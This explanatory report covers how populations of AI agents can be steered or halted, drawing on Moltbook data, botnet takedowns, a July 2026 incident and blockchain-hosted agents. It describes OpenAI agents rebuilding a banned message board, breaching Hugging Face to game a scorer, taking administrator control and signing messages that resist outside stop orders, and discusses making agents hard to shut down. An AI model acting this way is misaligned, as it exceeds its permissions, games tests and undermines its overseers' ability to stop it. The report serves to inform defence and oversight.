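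Neither set of experiments depends on whether the committed agent is right. A supervisor at the hub of a star could presumably correct most of the leaves, just as the attacker misled most of them. The supervisor might well do better, since a correct answer is easier to defend, but Abedini and colleagues tested only wrong answers. Whoever controls a well-connected agent gets its influence, so if a design lets a supervisor correct 10,000 agents through 260 of them, an attacker needs to take over only those 260.

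Passaro and colleagues point out that ordinary agents with fixed opinions can carry out such an attack just by occupying well-connected positions, without a break-in or malicious text. A filter for self-spreading prompts would not flag their messages.

Making all agents more stubborn protects them against attackers, but it also makes them harder to correct and makes it harder for them to agree when they need to. A network with fewer hubs has a similar effect. In the simulations, the best-placed minority needed about two-fifths as many agents as the worst-placed one in the network with few hubs, compared with less than a tenth as many in the network with large hubs. A well-placed minority therefore has less of an advantage in the flatter network, whether it is attacking the population or correcting it.

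To favour the supervisor, agents need a way to tell whom to trust. In a test by Abedini and colleagues, the system's owner asked every agent ten questions with known answers and attached a trust score to its messages. The other agents had instructions to give more weight to messages with high scores. For Qwen3-235B, this cut the attacker's success rate from 22% to 3%.

An attacker that misled the others only after answering the test questions correctly succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 95% of the time, up from 9% with no defence, because the agents had instructions to believe it. When the owner kept testing on a random fifth of the later questions, the rate fell to 15%. Trust scores based on past performance are therefore useful only if somebody keeps checking them. They also add a central component to the system, since anyone who can edit the scores decides whom the whole group believes.

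The supervisor could also hold the hubs permanently. Going by the medians for the network with large hubs, an attacker limited to random positions would need about six times as many agents as one who could choose the hubs. This would take a few hundred agents in 10,000, and the supervisor would have to know which agents are the hubs and be allowed to run them. That seems feasible in a company's own system, but where agents belong to thousands of owners, the supervisor would have to earn the hub positions like everyone else.

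### How concentrated Moltbook is

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, is an unplanned network of agents with many owners. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, tracked 11,874 Moltbook agents for 30 days from late January 2026. The top 1%, or about 120 agents, accounted for 29% of all engagement. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and that well-connected agents interacted mostly with poorly connected ones.

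Several teams measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one member has everything. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a coefficient of 0.839 for activity, with 85.1% of posts in ten communities. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered Moltbook's first 12 days and found 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received, so although many agents wrote posts, a tiny number got nearly all the upvotes.

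The influence also ran mostly one way. Price and colleagues drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post, and only about 1% of these links were mutual. The agents that commented on many posts were largely different from those whose posts attracted many comments. Lu and colleagues, who studied 174,458 agents active between January and March, describe the typical discussion as a broadcast, in which one agent posts and others comment without responding to each other. This pattern is close to a collection of stars, each with one author linked to many commenters. Such a network would be very hard to control in Liu and colleagues' strict sense, which requires steering each agent separately, but a popular author can easily put the same message in front of many agents.

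There are good reasons to doubt that the one-in-six figure from the naming game carries over to the site. If it did, the 120 busiest agents would be more than enough to change a convention there. But engagement includes upvotes, which may involve very little reading. The site's interface also gave Price and colleagues at most 100 comments per post, so their data cut off the most popular discussions. Lu and colleagues found at least one sign of coordinated puppet accounts in 66% of agents, so some of the apparent crowd may be a few people with many accounts. Connections were still unevenly distributed after those agents were removed, with a Gini coefficient of 0.78.

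A supervisor could not take over the popular positions once and keep them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no stable set of central agents on Moltbook, and Price and colleagues report that the median account was active for about two and a half minutes in total. However, Lu and colleagues found high inequality in each of the eight weeks they studied. High inequality and the lack of stable central agents can both be true if a few agents always dominate but which ones do keeps changing. A list of hubs would then go out of date quickly.

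An ordinary agent that posted a correction would probably get no response, since 93.5% of posts received no replies. Coordination might help. Mukherjee and colleagues report that posts several agents engaged with at almost the same time received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts, though popular posts may simply attract simultaneous comments. Attackers can also coordinate this way, without anyone's permission. Meta can make corrections more reliably than individual or coordinated agents by editing the site's instruction file.

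## Taking down peer-to-peer botnets

Persuading a population through a few of its members takes time, and it fails if the other members ignore them. Police and security companies have had to stop large populations of programs whose operators wanted them to keep running, which made the job harder. An older case at Xerox was easier because the people trying to stop the programs had written them.

### The Xerox worm

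In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe harmless programs that they ran on a network of more than 100 computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. A worm consisted of copies, called segments, running on several idle machines. Each segment kept a list of the others. If one stopped communicating, the rest treated it as failed, and one of them found another idle machine and copied the program onto it. Switching off a single machine therefore could not stop a worm.

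Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. They suspect that one copy of the program had become corrupted, so every machine the worm reached crashed as soon as the program started. Each crash left the worm a segment short, so the surviving segments kept looking for more machines. Restarting a crashed computer made it available for the worm to crash again, and some of the computers that might have been running the worm were in locked rooms.

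Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built a stop command into the worm. A separate control program sent one message over the network, and every segment stopped. About 100 crashed machines were left around the building, and because the network had no way to restart them, somebody had to walk to each one.

The runaway growth was never fully explained, but some causes were identified. Suppose a worm has two segments and the cable between them fails. Each segment treats the other as lost and starts a replacement, leaving two worms that both keep running after the cable is repaired. Splitting a population that replaces its missing members can therefore make it larger.

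Shoch and Hupp later made a segment shut itself down if it repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others. They also added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After the initial tests, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month. But the stop order had worked because they wrote every copy, the copies still responded to the order, and one local network reached them all.

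### Central and peer-to-peer command

A botnet is a group of computers, called bots, that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic.

In the simplest botnets, every bot receives commands from one server, so seizing that server cuts off all the bots. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots and exchanges commands and updates with them, so the network keeps working if any one server is lost.

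This design decentralizes the messages but usually not the coordination. In every peer-to-peer botnet active in late 2012, the operators signed their commands with a secret key, and bots ignored commands without a valid signature. Whoever held the key could correct the whole population with one update. Such a botnet is hard for outsiders to control, but its resilience does not make it any harder for its operators to control.

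### Which botnets were vulnerable

In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) studied twelve variants of peer-to-peer botnets and estimated the sizes of the eleven networks active in November 2012. They asked each bot for its contacts, then asked those contacts for theirs, and so on. They also placed their own machine in the network and waited for bots to contact it. The table gives the number of internet addresses each method found in 24 hours.

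| Network | Asking bots for contacts | Waiting for bots to make contact |
|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 |
| GameOver Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, largest network | 350,436 | 443,039 |

The first method misses many bots because home routers and firewalls block incoming connections, and some botnets leave machines behind them off their contact lists. For Sality, it would have missed about 98% of the addresses. The second method counts some machines more than once because their addresses change. GameOver Zeus gave each bot a permanent identifier, and counting those produced a total of about 140,000 bots instead of 193,495.

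Up to 25,000 new machines also joined GameOver Zeus each day, so its membership would change during any slow removal of individual bots.

Rossow and colleagues then tested how well the networks would withstand disruption. They point out that any peer-to-peer botnet is vulnerable because its bots must cooperate but, without a central authority, cannot check one another's identities. Defenders can therefore try sinkholing, which means joining the network and replacing the bots' contacts with the defenders' own machines. If it works, the bots communicate only with those machines.

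| Botnet | How hard it was to redirect | What bots could do after losing contact |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Relatively easy | Look up a preset domain name that led to another bot |
| ZeroAccess | Feasible, and likely to succeed over time | No backup channel |
| Sality | Very hard, because bots kept contacts that had a good record | No backup channel, though malware it had already installed might have helped it recover |
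| GameOver Zeus | Hard, partly because bots blocked addresses that contacted them too often | Try preset addresses, then a list of 1,000 domain names that changed every week |

The operators of Storm, an earlier botnet, did not sign their commands, so anyone who understood the protocol could give its bots orders. Every network Rossow and colleagues studied was vulnerable to at least one kind of disruption.

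How long a botnet survived was a poor guide to its resilience. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived families, yet Rossow and colleagues judged it fairly easy to redirect, so presumably nobody had yet made a serious attempt. Kelihos lasted because new versions kept appearing after takeovers. Defenders took over the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, and a third was running by the end of that year.

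Defenders could also cut the links between bots without replacing them. Rossow and colleagues consider this a last resort because it cuts off the defenders too. Defenders could no longer change their plan, and they would lose the record of infected machines, which internet providers need in order to warn the owners. When the researchers cut off single bots as a test, those that could accept incoming connections soon recovered because other bots still had them on their lists.

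### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus appeared in September 2011 and stole banking passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014) puts the losses at more than $100 million and cites estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers. A count after the takedown found only about 200,000. The estimates may include machines that were rarely online or already cleaned.

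*Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) describes the network's several layers from the investigators' side. Ordinary bots passed one another daily changes to their settings and weekly software updates. The operators chose some bots as relays, which carried stolen data and commands between the other bots and the operators. Further intermediate machines sat between the relays and the operators' own servers. The weekly list of domain names was the backup. By registering just one of those names, the operators could give new instructions to bots that had lost touch.

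Two attempts to take over the network failed. One team member, interviewed anonymously by Krebs on Security (2014), said that during the first attempt the team had not known about the relays, through which the bots could still reach their operators. The second attempt captured about 97% of the bots (Andriesse, 2018, *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown*), but the backup domains kept the effect from lasting, and the relays still worked. Losing 97% of the nodes would have destroyed every network in the earlier percolation examples, but these bots could still reach their operators through channels the takeover had left open.

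The operators responded to each attempt. After the second, they made bots automatically block any address that contacted them too often, and in June 2013 they changed how the bots encrypted their messages. But the same team member told Krebs on Security that the operators had overreacted in places and added features that the defenders could later use against them.

The third attempt, Operation Tovar, targeted all the layers at once. On 7 May 2014, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk, as Lincoln Daily News reported. The takeover began on 30 May, according to Shadowserver (2014), a non-profit security group that took part. Researchers redirected both the ordinary bots and the relays, which required help from internet providers. They had worked out how the software generated its domain names, so they knew every week's list in advance.

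Some of the companies that manage domain names cooperated voluntarily, and others needed a court order. An American court had no authority over the managers of Russian domains, so it ordered American internet providers to block connections to the Russian names on the list.

The U.S. Department of Justice said it had help from agencies in 12 countries, the European Union's cybercrime centre, and 15 companies and non-profit groups. University researchers also took part, and the domain companies and internet providers had to carry out the court's orders. With so many participants, the plan was hard to keep secret. Andriesse says a leak by the security company McAfee almost ruined the operation.

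By July, all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the government's substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014). The operation had separated the bots from their operators, but removing the malicious software from the machines went more slowly. CRN's *DOJ* reports that the number of infected computers fell from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July, a drop of 31%. Andriesse notes that the defenders could in principle have sent the bots their own commands, but they chose not to remove anything remotely.

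The operators never regained the old network. A new version of the malware appeared on 10 July, less than six weeks after the takeover, and Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-Emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* (2014) found that it had replaced the peer-to-peer layer with central servers. These had 1,000 possible domain names a day. When researchers took over one of those names, only 177 machines contacted it in the first 12 hours, though Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* describes continued growth. According to Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist*, the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, stayed free in Russia despite a $3 million reward.

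### Emotet, Glupteba and Lumma

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details, and its operators later charged other criminals to install their malware through it. It ran on several hundred servers arranged in tiers. American prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. During 2020, defenders quietly used a bug in Emotet to keep it from installing on protected machines for about six months, until the operators changed the software.

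In January 2021, agencies from eight countries, coordinated by Europol and its judicial counterpart Eurojust, took over the servers from which Emotet's bots downloaded updates. The police used these servers to send out a version of Emotet that would uninstall itself on 25 April. This halted the bots that received it, whereas Operation Tovar had only cut its bots off from their operators. The update did not remove other malware that had arrived through Emotet.

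Police do this rarely, partly because it means changing software on people's computers without their consent. Andriesse recalls that the Dutch police unit that took full control of the Bredolab botnet in 2010 received a Big Brother Award, a mock prize for invading privacy. Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown. Its operators rebuilt it with the help of TrickBot, another group's botnet, which installed the new version on machines it already controlled.

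The Glupteba botnet had infected about a million Windows computers when Google acted against it in December 2021. Its bots normally received commands from central servers, but if they lost contact, they could look up the address of a new server in the public record of Bitcoin transactions. Nobody can delete an entry in that record or order a company to remove it. Google worked with Cloudflare and other infrastructure companies to take down servers, closed more than a thousand accounts that the operators used, and sued two men in Russia. It warned that the operators would probably use the Bitcoin record to regain control.

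Google later reported that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78%. But the security company Nozomi Networks found a new Glupteba campaign that had started in June 2022, six months after the takedown. The bots' fallback, the Bitcoin record, was impossible to remove, but investigators could fairly easily read the same messages as the bots, which is how Nozomi found the campaign.

The takedown of Lumma in May 2025 had a similar result. Lumma was a password-stealing program that its developer rented to other criminals, and Microsoft had found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months. It used central servers, with backup addresses posted on Telegram and on the gaming service Steam. Microsoft, American and Japanese authorities, Europol and several internet companies took about 2,300 domain names away from the operators. By July, Lumma's activity had nearly returned to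 its earlier level, according to the security company Trend Micro.

Peer-to-peer command made a takedown harder. The team that took down GameOver Zeus had studied the network for two and a half years and needed three attempts, while investigators who find a central server can cut off its bots by seizing it. Yet the peer-to-peer network is the only one of the four that stayed down, and its operators gave up the design afterwards. Four cases are too few to conclude that decentralized botnets stay down longer. It more likely stayed down because two failures had taught the defenders to close every backup route before they began.

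The bots in each botnet also shared something that defenders could use. All GameOver Zeus bots followed the same protocol and generated the same list of domain names, Emotet's bots accepted updates from the same servers, and Glupteba's read the same public record. Each botnet's bots also had the same operators, most of whom remained free. This probably explains the comebacks better than any feature of the networks, since people who still have the code, money and contacts can infect new machines.

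### How AI agents differ

A bot follows a fixed program, so any change of tactics has to come from its operators. The operators of GameOver Zeus, for example, had to write its blocking rule and send it to the bots as a software update. AI agents could each change tactics on their own within minutes. They might also notice that their new contacts behave oddly. They might even read about a planned takedown on the web, so a leak like McAfee's could do more damage.

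However, members that adapt separately still need a way to find one another after losing contact, and it has to be predictable enough for all of them to arrive at the same place. Defenders could prepare for GameOver Zeus's backup domains because they had a copy of the program that generated them. Agents that each improvised a meeting place would be harder to anticipate, but they would also have more trouble finding each other. If they all ran the same model, defenders could run it too and see which meeting places it tends to generate.

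The largest practical difference between botnets and AI agents is the hardware they need. GameOver Zeus ran unnoticed in the background on ordinary office computers. A capable AI model needs far more memory and computing power, so many agents rely on a hosted model and the provider can cut them off, as Anthropic could have done with OpenClaw. No company had that power over a botnet. Even an agent with its own copy of the weights, including one that copies itself, needs a fairly powerful computer, and it is harder to hijack such a computer without the owner noticing a slowdown than to hide a small program.

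The law may help less with agents than it did with botnets. The infected computers belonged to victims who had good reason to want the software gone, and a judge could approve the redirection without taking anything legitimate from them. Most people who run AI agents installed them on purpose and depend on them for work. These owners are easier to identify than an anonymous criminal and more likely to obey an order, but they can also contest it in court. A halt that needs thousands of them to comply could take far too long in an emergency.

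## The OpenAI agents that rebuilt their message board in July 2026

In July 2026, a population of AI agents rebuilt its message board two days after OpenAI wiped the old one. No person told the agents to do this, whereas botnets returned after takedowns because their operators rebuilt them. Hundreds of the agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI owned both the models and the computers they ran on, so it needed nobody's permission to stop the agents, but the halt took until 29 July to complete.

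OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. It was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their investigation was limited to events up to 13 July. The roughly 1,300 agent transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, so many of their counts are estimates.

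### Notes in a package service

OpenAI tests and trains its models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with little or no internet access. Agents still needed to install software there, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, through one shared login. Agents in separate sandboxes were not supposed to communicate, but they could all write to Artifactory.

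On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, without needing to exploit a security flaw. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board.

On 4 July, the agents sent so many requests that the service went down. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, and early the next morning switched to a new copy with no messages. Engineers blocked the flaw they had found and stopped giving new workloads the shared login. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

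By 16:01 UTC on 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again, using a different feature of the same service. This was 63 hours after the rebuilt service came online, but only about 19 hours after the earliest agents in METR's records started running.

Later that evening, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 independently started another board, which became the main one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part.

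The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to convince an automated scorer that they had solved such tasks in the intended way, and that they attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running the check they were trying to pass.

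About 700 agents joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

### Coordinators and a successor

Nobody appointed a leader for the main board, but one agent soon did much of the organising. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 decided that the second agent could take over its research and posted its notes as a file. The second agent used the notes to skip work that PHASEONE10841 had already done, and began assigning tasks to other agents.

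METR estimates that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. Its influence was wider than these shares because agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

The founder was still running later that day, so this was a planned handover rather than a recovery from a loss. The handover shows why limiting each agent's budget did not limit the population. An agent's findings stayed on the board for others to use after its budget ran out. Agents near the end of their budgets also volunteered for experiments that might crash them, since they would lose little if they crashed.

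Smaller teams also coped with missing members. In one, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, received no objection and replaced the file with its own copy. When the first agent came back, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone.

The nearest thing to a test of hub removal came by accident around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that some outside process killed the agents but does not know what it was.

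Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued. About 23 hours later, the remaining agents copied Hugging Face's source code, and on 13 July a different agent was coordinating much of the work. The effect of losing the coordinators is hard to judge, because many ordinary members disappeared with them and the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

Most agents did not need orders to join the attack. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an assignment or a division of labour among the reasons of only 25, whereas 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours of another agent posting a way into Hugging Face's systems. Removing the coordinators beforehand might therefore have changed little.

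The agents also posted their own stop signals, HOLD and VETO, to avoid interfering with one another's work, and they often obeyed them. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

Until 13 July, messages carried no proof of who had sent them, so OpenAI's staff could in principle have posted a HOLD. That day, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, much as botnet operators sign their commands. At least 19 agents published keys, although one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The agents were worried about confusion among themselves, but signatures would also make it harder for an outsider to send them a stop order.

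### How long the halt took

The dates below come from OpenAI's report, except that METR supplies the date on which Hugging Face cut off the agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the package service offline and rebuilds it. |
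| 7 July | Evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access to its systems. |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool raises another alert. |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI disables 311 repositories that the agents used for messages and blocks new ExploitGym runs. |
| 23 July | All workloads using this family of models have reportedly shut down, and OpenAI has locked the weights. |
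| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version from the same family. |

The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI began to halt anything. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

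On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents gained access to 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's systems and created a new administrator account. Some of the secrets belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A delay in halting agents can therefore give them time to gain access that might make them harder to monitor or stop later.

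The halt took one day or ten, depending on what had to stop. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had stopped the evaluation behind the attack and blocked anyone from launching it again. But the main model was also running elsewhere, and the company did not end all training and use of it until 25 July. The version found on 29 July was a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, and was handling little traffic.

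OpenAI took ten days from the second alert, or 32 from the first, to stop every member. It did not need another owner's agreement or a court order. The delay after 19 July probably came from working out what was running and where.

### What survived each removal

The rebuild of 5–6 July removed the messages, the shared login and the known flaw, but left a package service that every agent could reach. METR notes that the service does not keep its users' activity separate, and that agents could create the new board with only the permissions needed to install packages. Engineers had closed the route agents had used to take control of the service, but agents could post messages without that control. OpenAI removed the service from this research environment only after the second alert.

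The agents launched on 7 July had no access to the erased messages, but most of those that used the board ran on the same internal research model as before. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, partly while the first board existed. In a later review of one training run, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes the model learned to cooperate through an official collaboration tool and then kept cooperating on tasks where the tool was switched off.

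That explanation is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the agents' impossible tasks, very large budgets and obvious shared place to write. Nobody has reported testing a similar model without this training history under the same conditions. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, which suggests that the behavior is not limited to one model.

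In preliminary experiments, OpenAI corrected part of the behaviour without retraining. It gave models the ExploitGym tasks together with the software and instructions that customers get with its coding product, Codex. This could reduce the rate at which they compromised systems outside the task to below 1% of its earlier level. Among tens of thousands of agents, a few might still compromise outside systems, and one agent was enough to start the main board.

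The third thing to survive was a set of files that the earlier agents had left in the package service. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code in these files and used them to regain administrator control. These agents had different final training and needed no contact with the earlier ones. Eric Wallace of OpenAI, quoted in IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026), said that a model that finds a way in "can leave the door open for other agents". METR also reports that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted its signing system.

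These remnants help explain the regrowth. Copies of one model reason alike, so they can arrive at a similar meeting place without the preset addresses that bots need to find one another again, especially if the copies share only a few places where they can write. OpenAI therefore had to secure the weights and clear out what the agents had left behind, as well as stop the agents.

### A partial fix or an owner that failed to notice

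On one reading, decentralized coordination defeated a partial fix. Fortune (2026) describes the agents as persistent and the attempt to curtail their messages as not entirely successful, which is a fair description of the week after 5 July. No single agent held the group together, and new agents rebuilt the board without instructions from the old ones.

But only the agents' coordination was decentralized. OpenAI controlled the weights, the computers and the original credentials. Even the messages were concentrated, since OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized communication that went through the package service. If OpenAI had kept the model switched off after 5 July, there would have been no agents to start another board.

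The other reading is that a single owner could have stopped everything but failed to notice what was happening. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) supports this reading, citing inadequate monitoring and the week that passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. METR found no agents that alerted a person and at most six that considered it.

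Some OpenAI staff noticed the board in late May and again on 27 June, when responders connected it to the right evaluation. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. The company had the authority and technical ability to intervene, but what some staff knew did not reach the people who could have ordered a wider stop. Its procedures also allowed a suspicious run to continue.

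With this amendment, the second reading explains more of what went wrong. The first still helps in judging what a smaller intervention would have achieved. Stopping the single run that raised the alarm in June would have been sensible, but it might not have prevented the attack, because later runs of the same model built a new board from nothing.

The case is weaker evidence about agents that try to avoid being stopped. METR found only rare and weak signs that these agents wanted to avoid human attention, and their deception mostly targeted the automated scorer. Agents that expected a shutdown could have used their three weeks of freedom after the June alert quite differently.

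### OpenAI's new shutdown rules

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to examine models' written reasoning and actions in more of its training and testing, and aims to eventually cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

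Under this rule, the uncertainty that let the run continue on 27 June would have been a reason to pause it. If both 30-minute targets were met, a pause would follow within about an hour of detection, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. The rule still works only if people follow it and monitors detect the problem. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own system against an attack it already understood.

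OpenAI is also working on a system that would terminate an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond "within a short period of time". The evaluation would then stop even if everybody was asleep or busy. The report does not give the waiting time. False alarms would also end legitimate tests, a drawback the company can presumably accept more easily in research than in a product that customers rely on.

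A third change addresses the slow search for running copies. OpenAI is building a company-wide tool to find and halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task. The description covers only evaluations, but the first board grew out of training runs. The tool's usefulness will therefore depend partly on whether OpenAI extends it to training. The broader pause rule applies to whatever activity raised the alert.

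The company is also deciding who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Unauthorized coordination between agents is now one of the signs that may require staff to escalate an incident. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI's Michael Dalton said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

### The European Commission's inquiry

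The European Commission is considering whether OpenAI broke the EU's AI Act. In October 2026 it asked for more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules.

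Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act may not cover the incidents because it exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission is also looking into an earlier incident in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored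 instructions and took control of a German website.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, four days after OpenAI shut down the last known checkpoint. The Commission sent its requests in October, almost three months after the attack. An inquiry this slow may persuade companies to prepare better shutdown procedures, but it cannot halt agents that are already running.

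## Agents that run on blockchains and rented hardware

OpenAI owned both the models and the computers that its agents used. Some developers deliberately build agents that have no such owner. Such an agent has its own money, pays for its own computing and runs on machines whose owners cannot see inside it. Supporters call it self-sovereign, meaning it owns itself.

### What such an agent consists of

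A blockchain is a record that many independent computers, called validators, keep identical copies of and add to by agreement. A smart contract is a program stored on that record. The validators all run it and check the result, and nobody, including its author, can change or stop it unless its code includes a way to do so. Smart contracts can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules.

A private key is a secret number that authorizes payments from a blockchain account. Whoever has the key controls the money, so an agent that keeps the only copy has sole control of its funds.

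A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that hides a running program and its data from everyone, including the machine's owner. It also produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running. An agent can generate its private key inside this environment, so that even its developer never sees the key.

An agent can rent a machine from a network that pays people in cryptocurrency for the use of their computers. Anyone who pays can rent one. One such network, Phala, offers machines with trusted execution environments. An agent can also use cryptocurrency to buy access to a model. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) notes that the company Venice.ai sells access to open models this way and does not require an account.

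The agent runs on a rented machine, while the blockchain keeps the money and the rules. The AI model does not run on the blockchain because every validator would have to repeat every calculation, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, consider prohibitive for large models. Validators could therefore block an agent's payments but could not switch off its program.

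Allen and colleagues also warn against assuming that an agent with a wallet is independent. An agent that can spend money without approval is automated, but its operator may still be able to shut down the server it runs on.

### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong (2026) use the term "infrastructural hardness" in *Sovereign Agents* for how far the systems an agent runs on resist intervention, shutdown or collapse. An agent on an ordinary cloud server has low hardness, however capable it is, because the cloud company can delete it. Hardness rises when more independent machines run the agent, when only the agent holds its keys, when changing the rules takes a collective decision, when the agent can fund itself without relying on any one provider, and when nobody can edit its code.

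The paper gives no way to measure hardness, but a rough one is easy to construct. Suppose an agent needs several services at once, and cutting off service $i$ takes at least $m_i$ parties acting together. The number of parties needed to stop the agent is then

$$\min_i m_i$$

For example, an agent might depend on a blockchain where 300 validators would have to block it, a rental network with 50 hosts, and a single social media site. If it needs all three, the site alone can stop it. Adding validators would not make the agent harder to stop, but being able to move to a second site would.

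### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the artist and researcher Andy Ayrey put on the social network X in June 2024. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its fans launched a cryptocurrency that briefly reached a market value of $1 billion. *Sovereign Agents* counts it as only partly sovereign because X could suspend its account. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports that Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust whose trustees would hold the bot's assets and guide its development.

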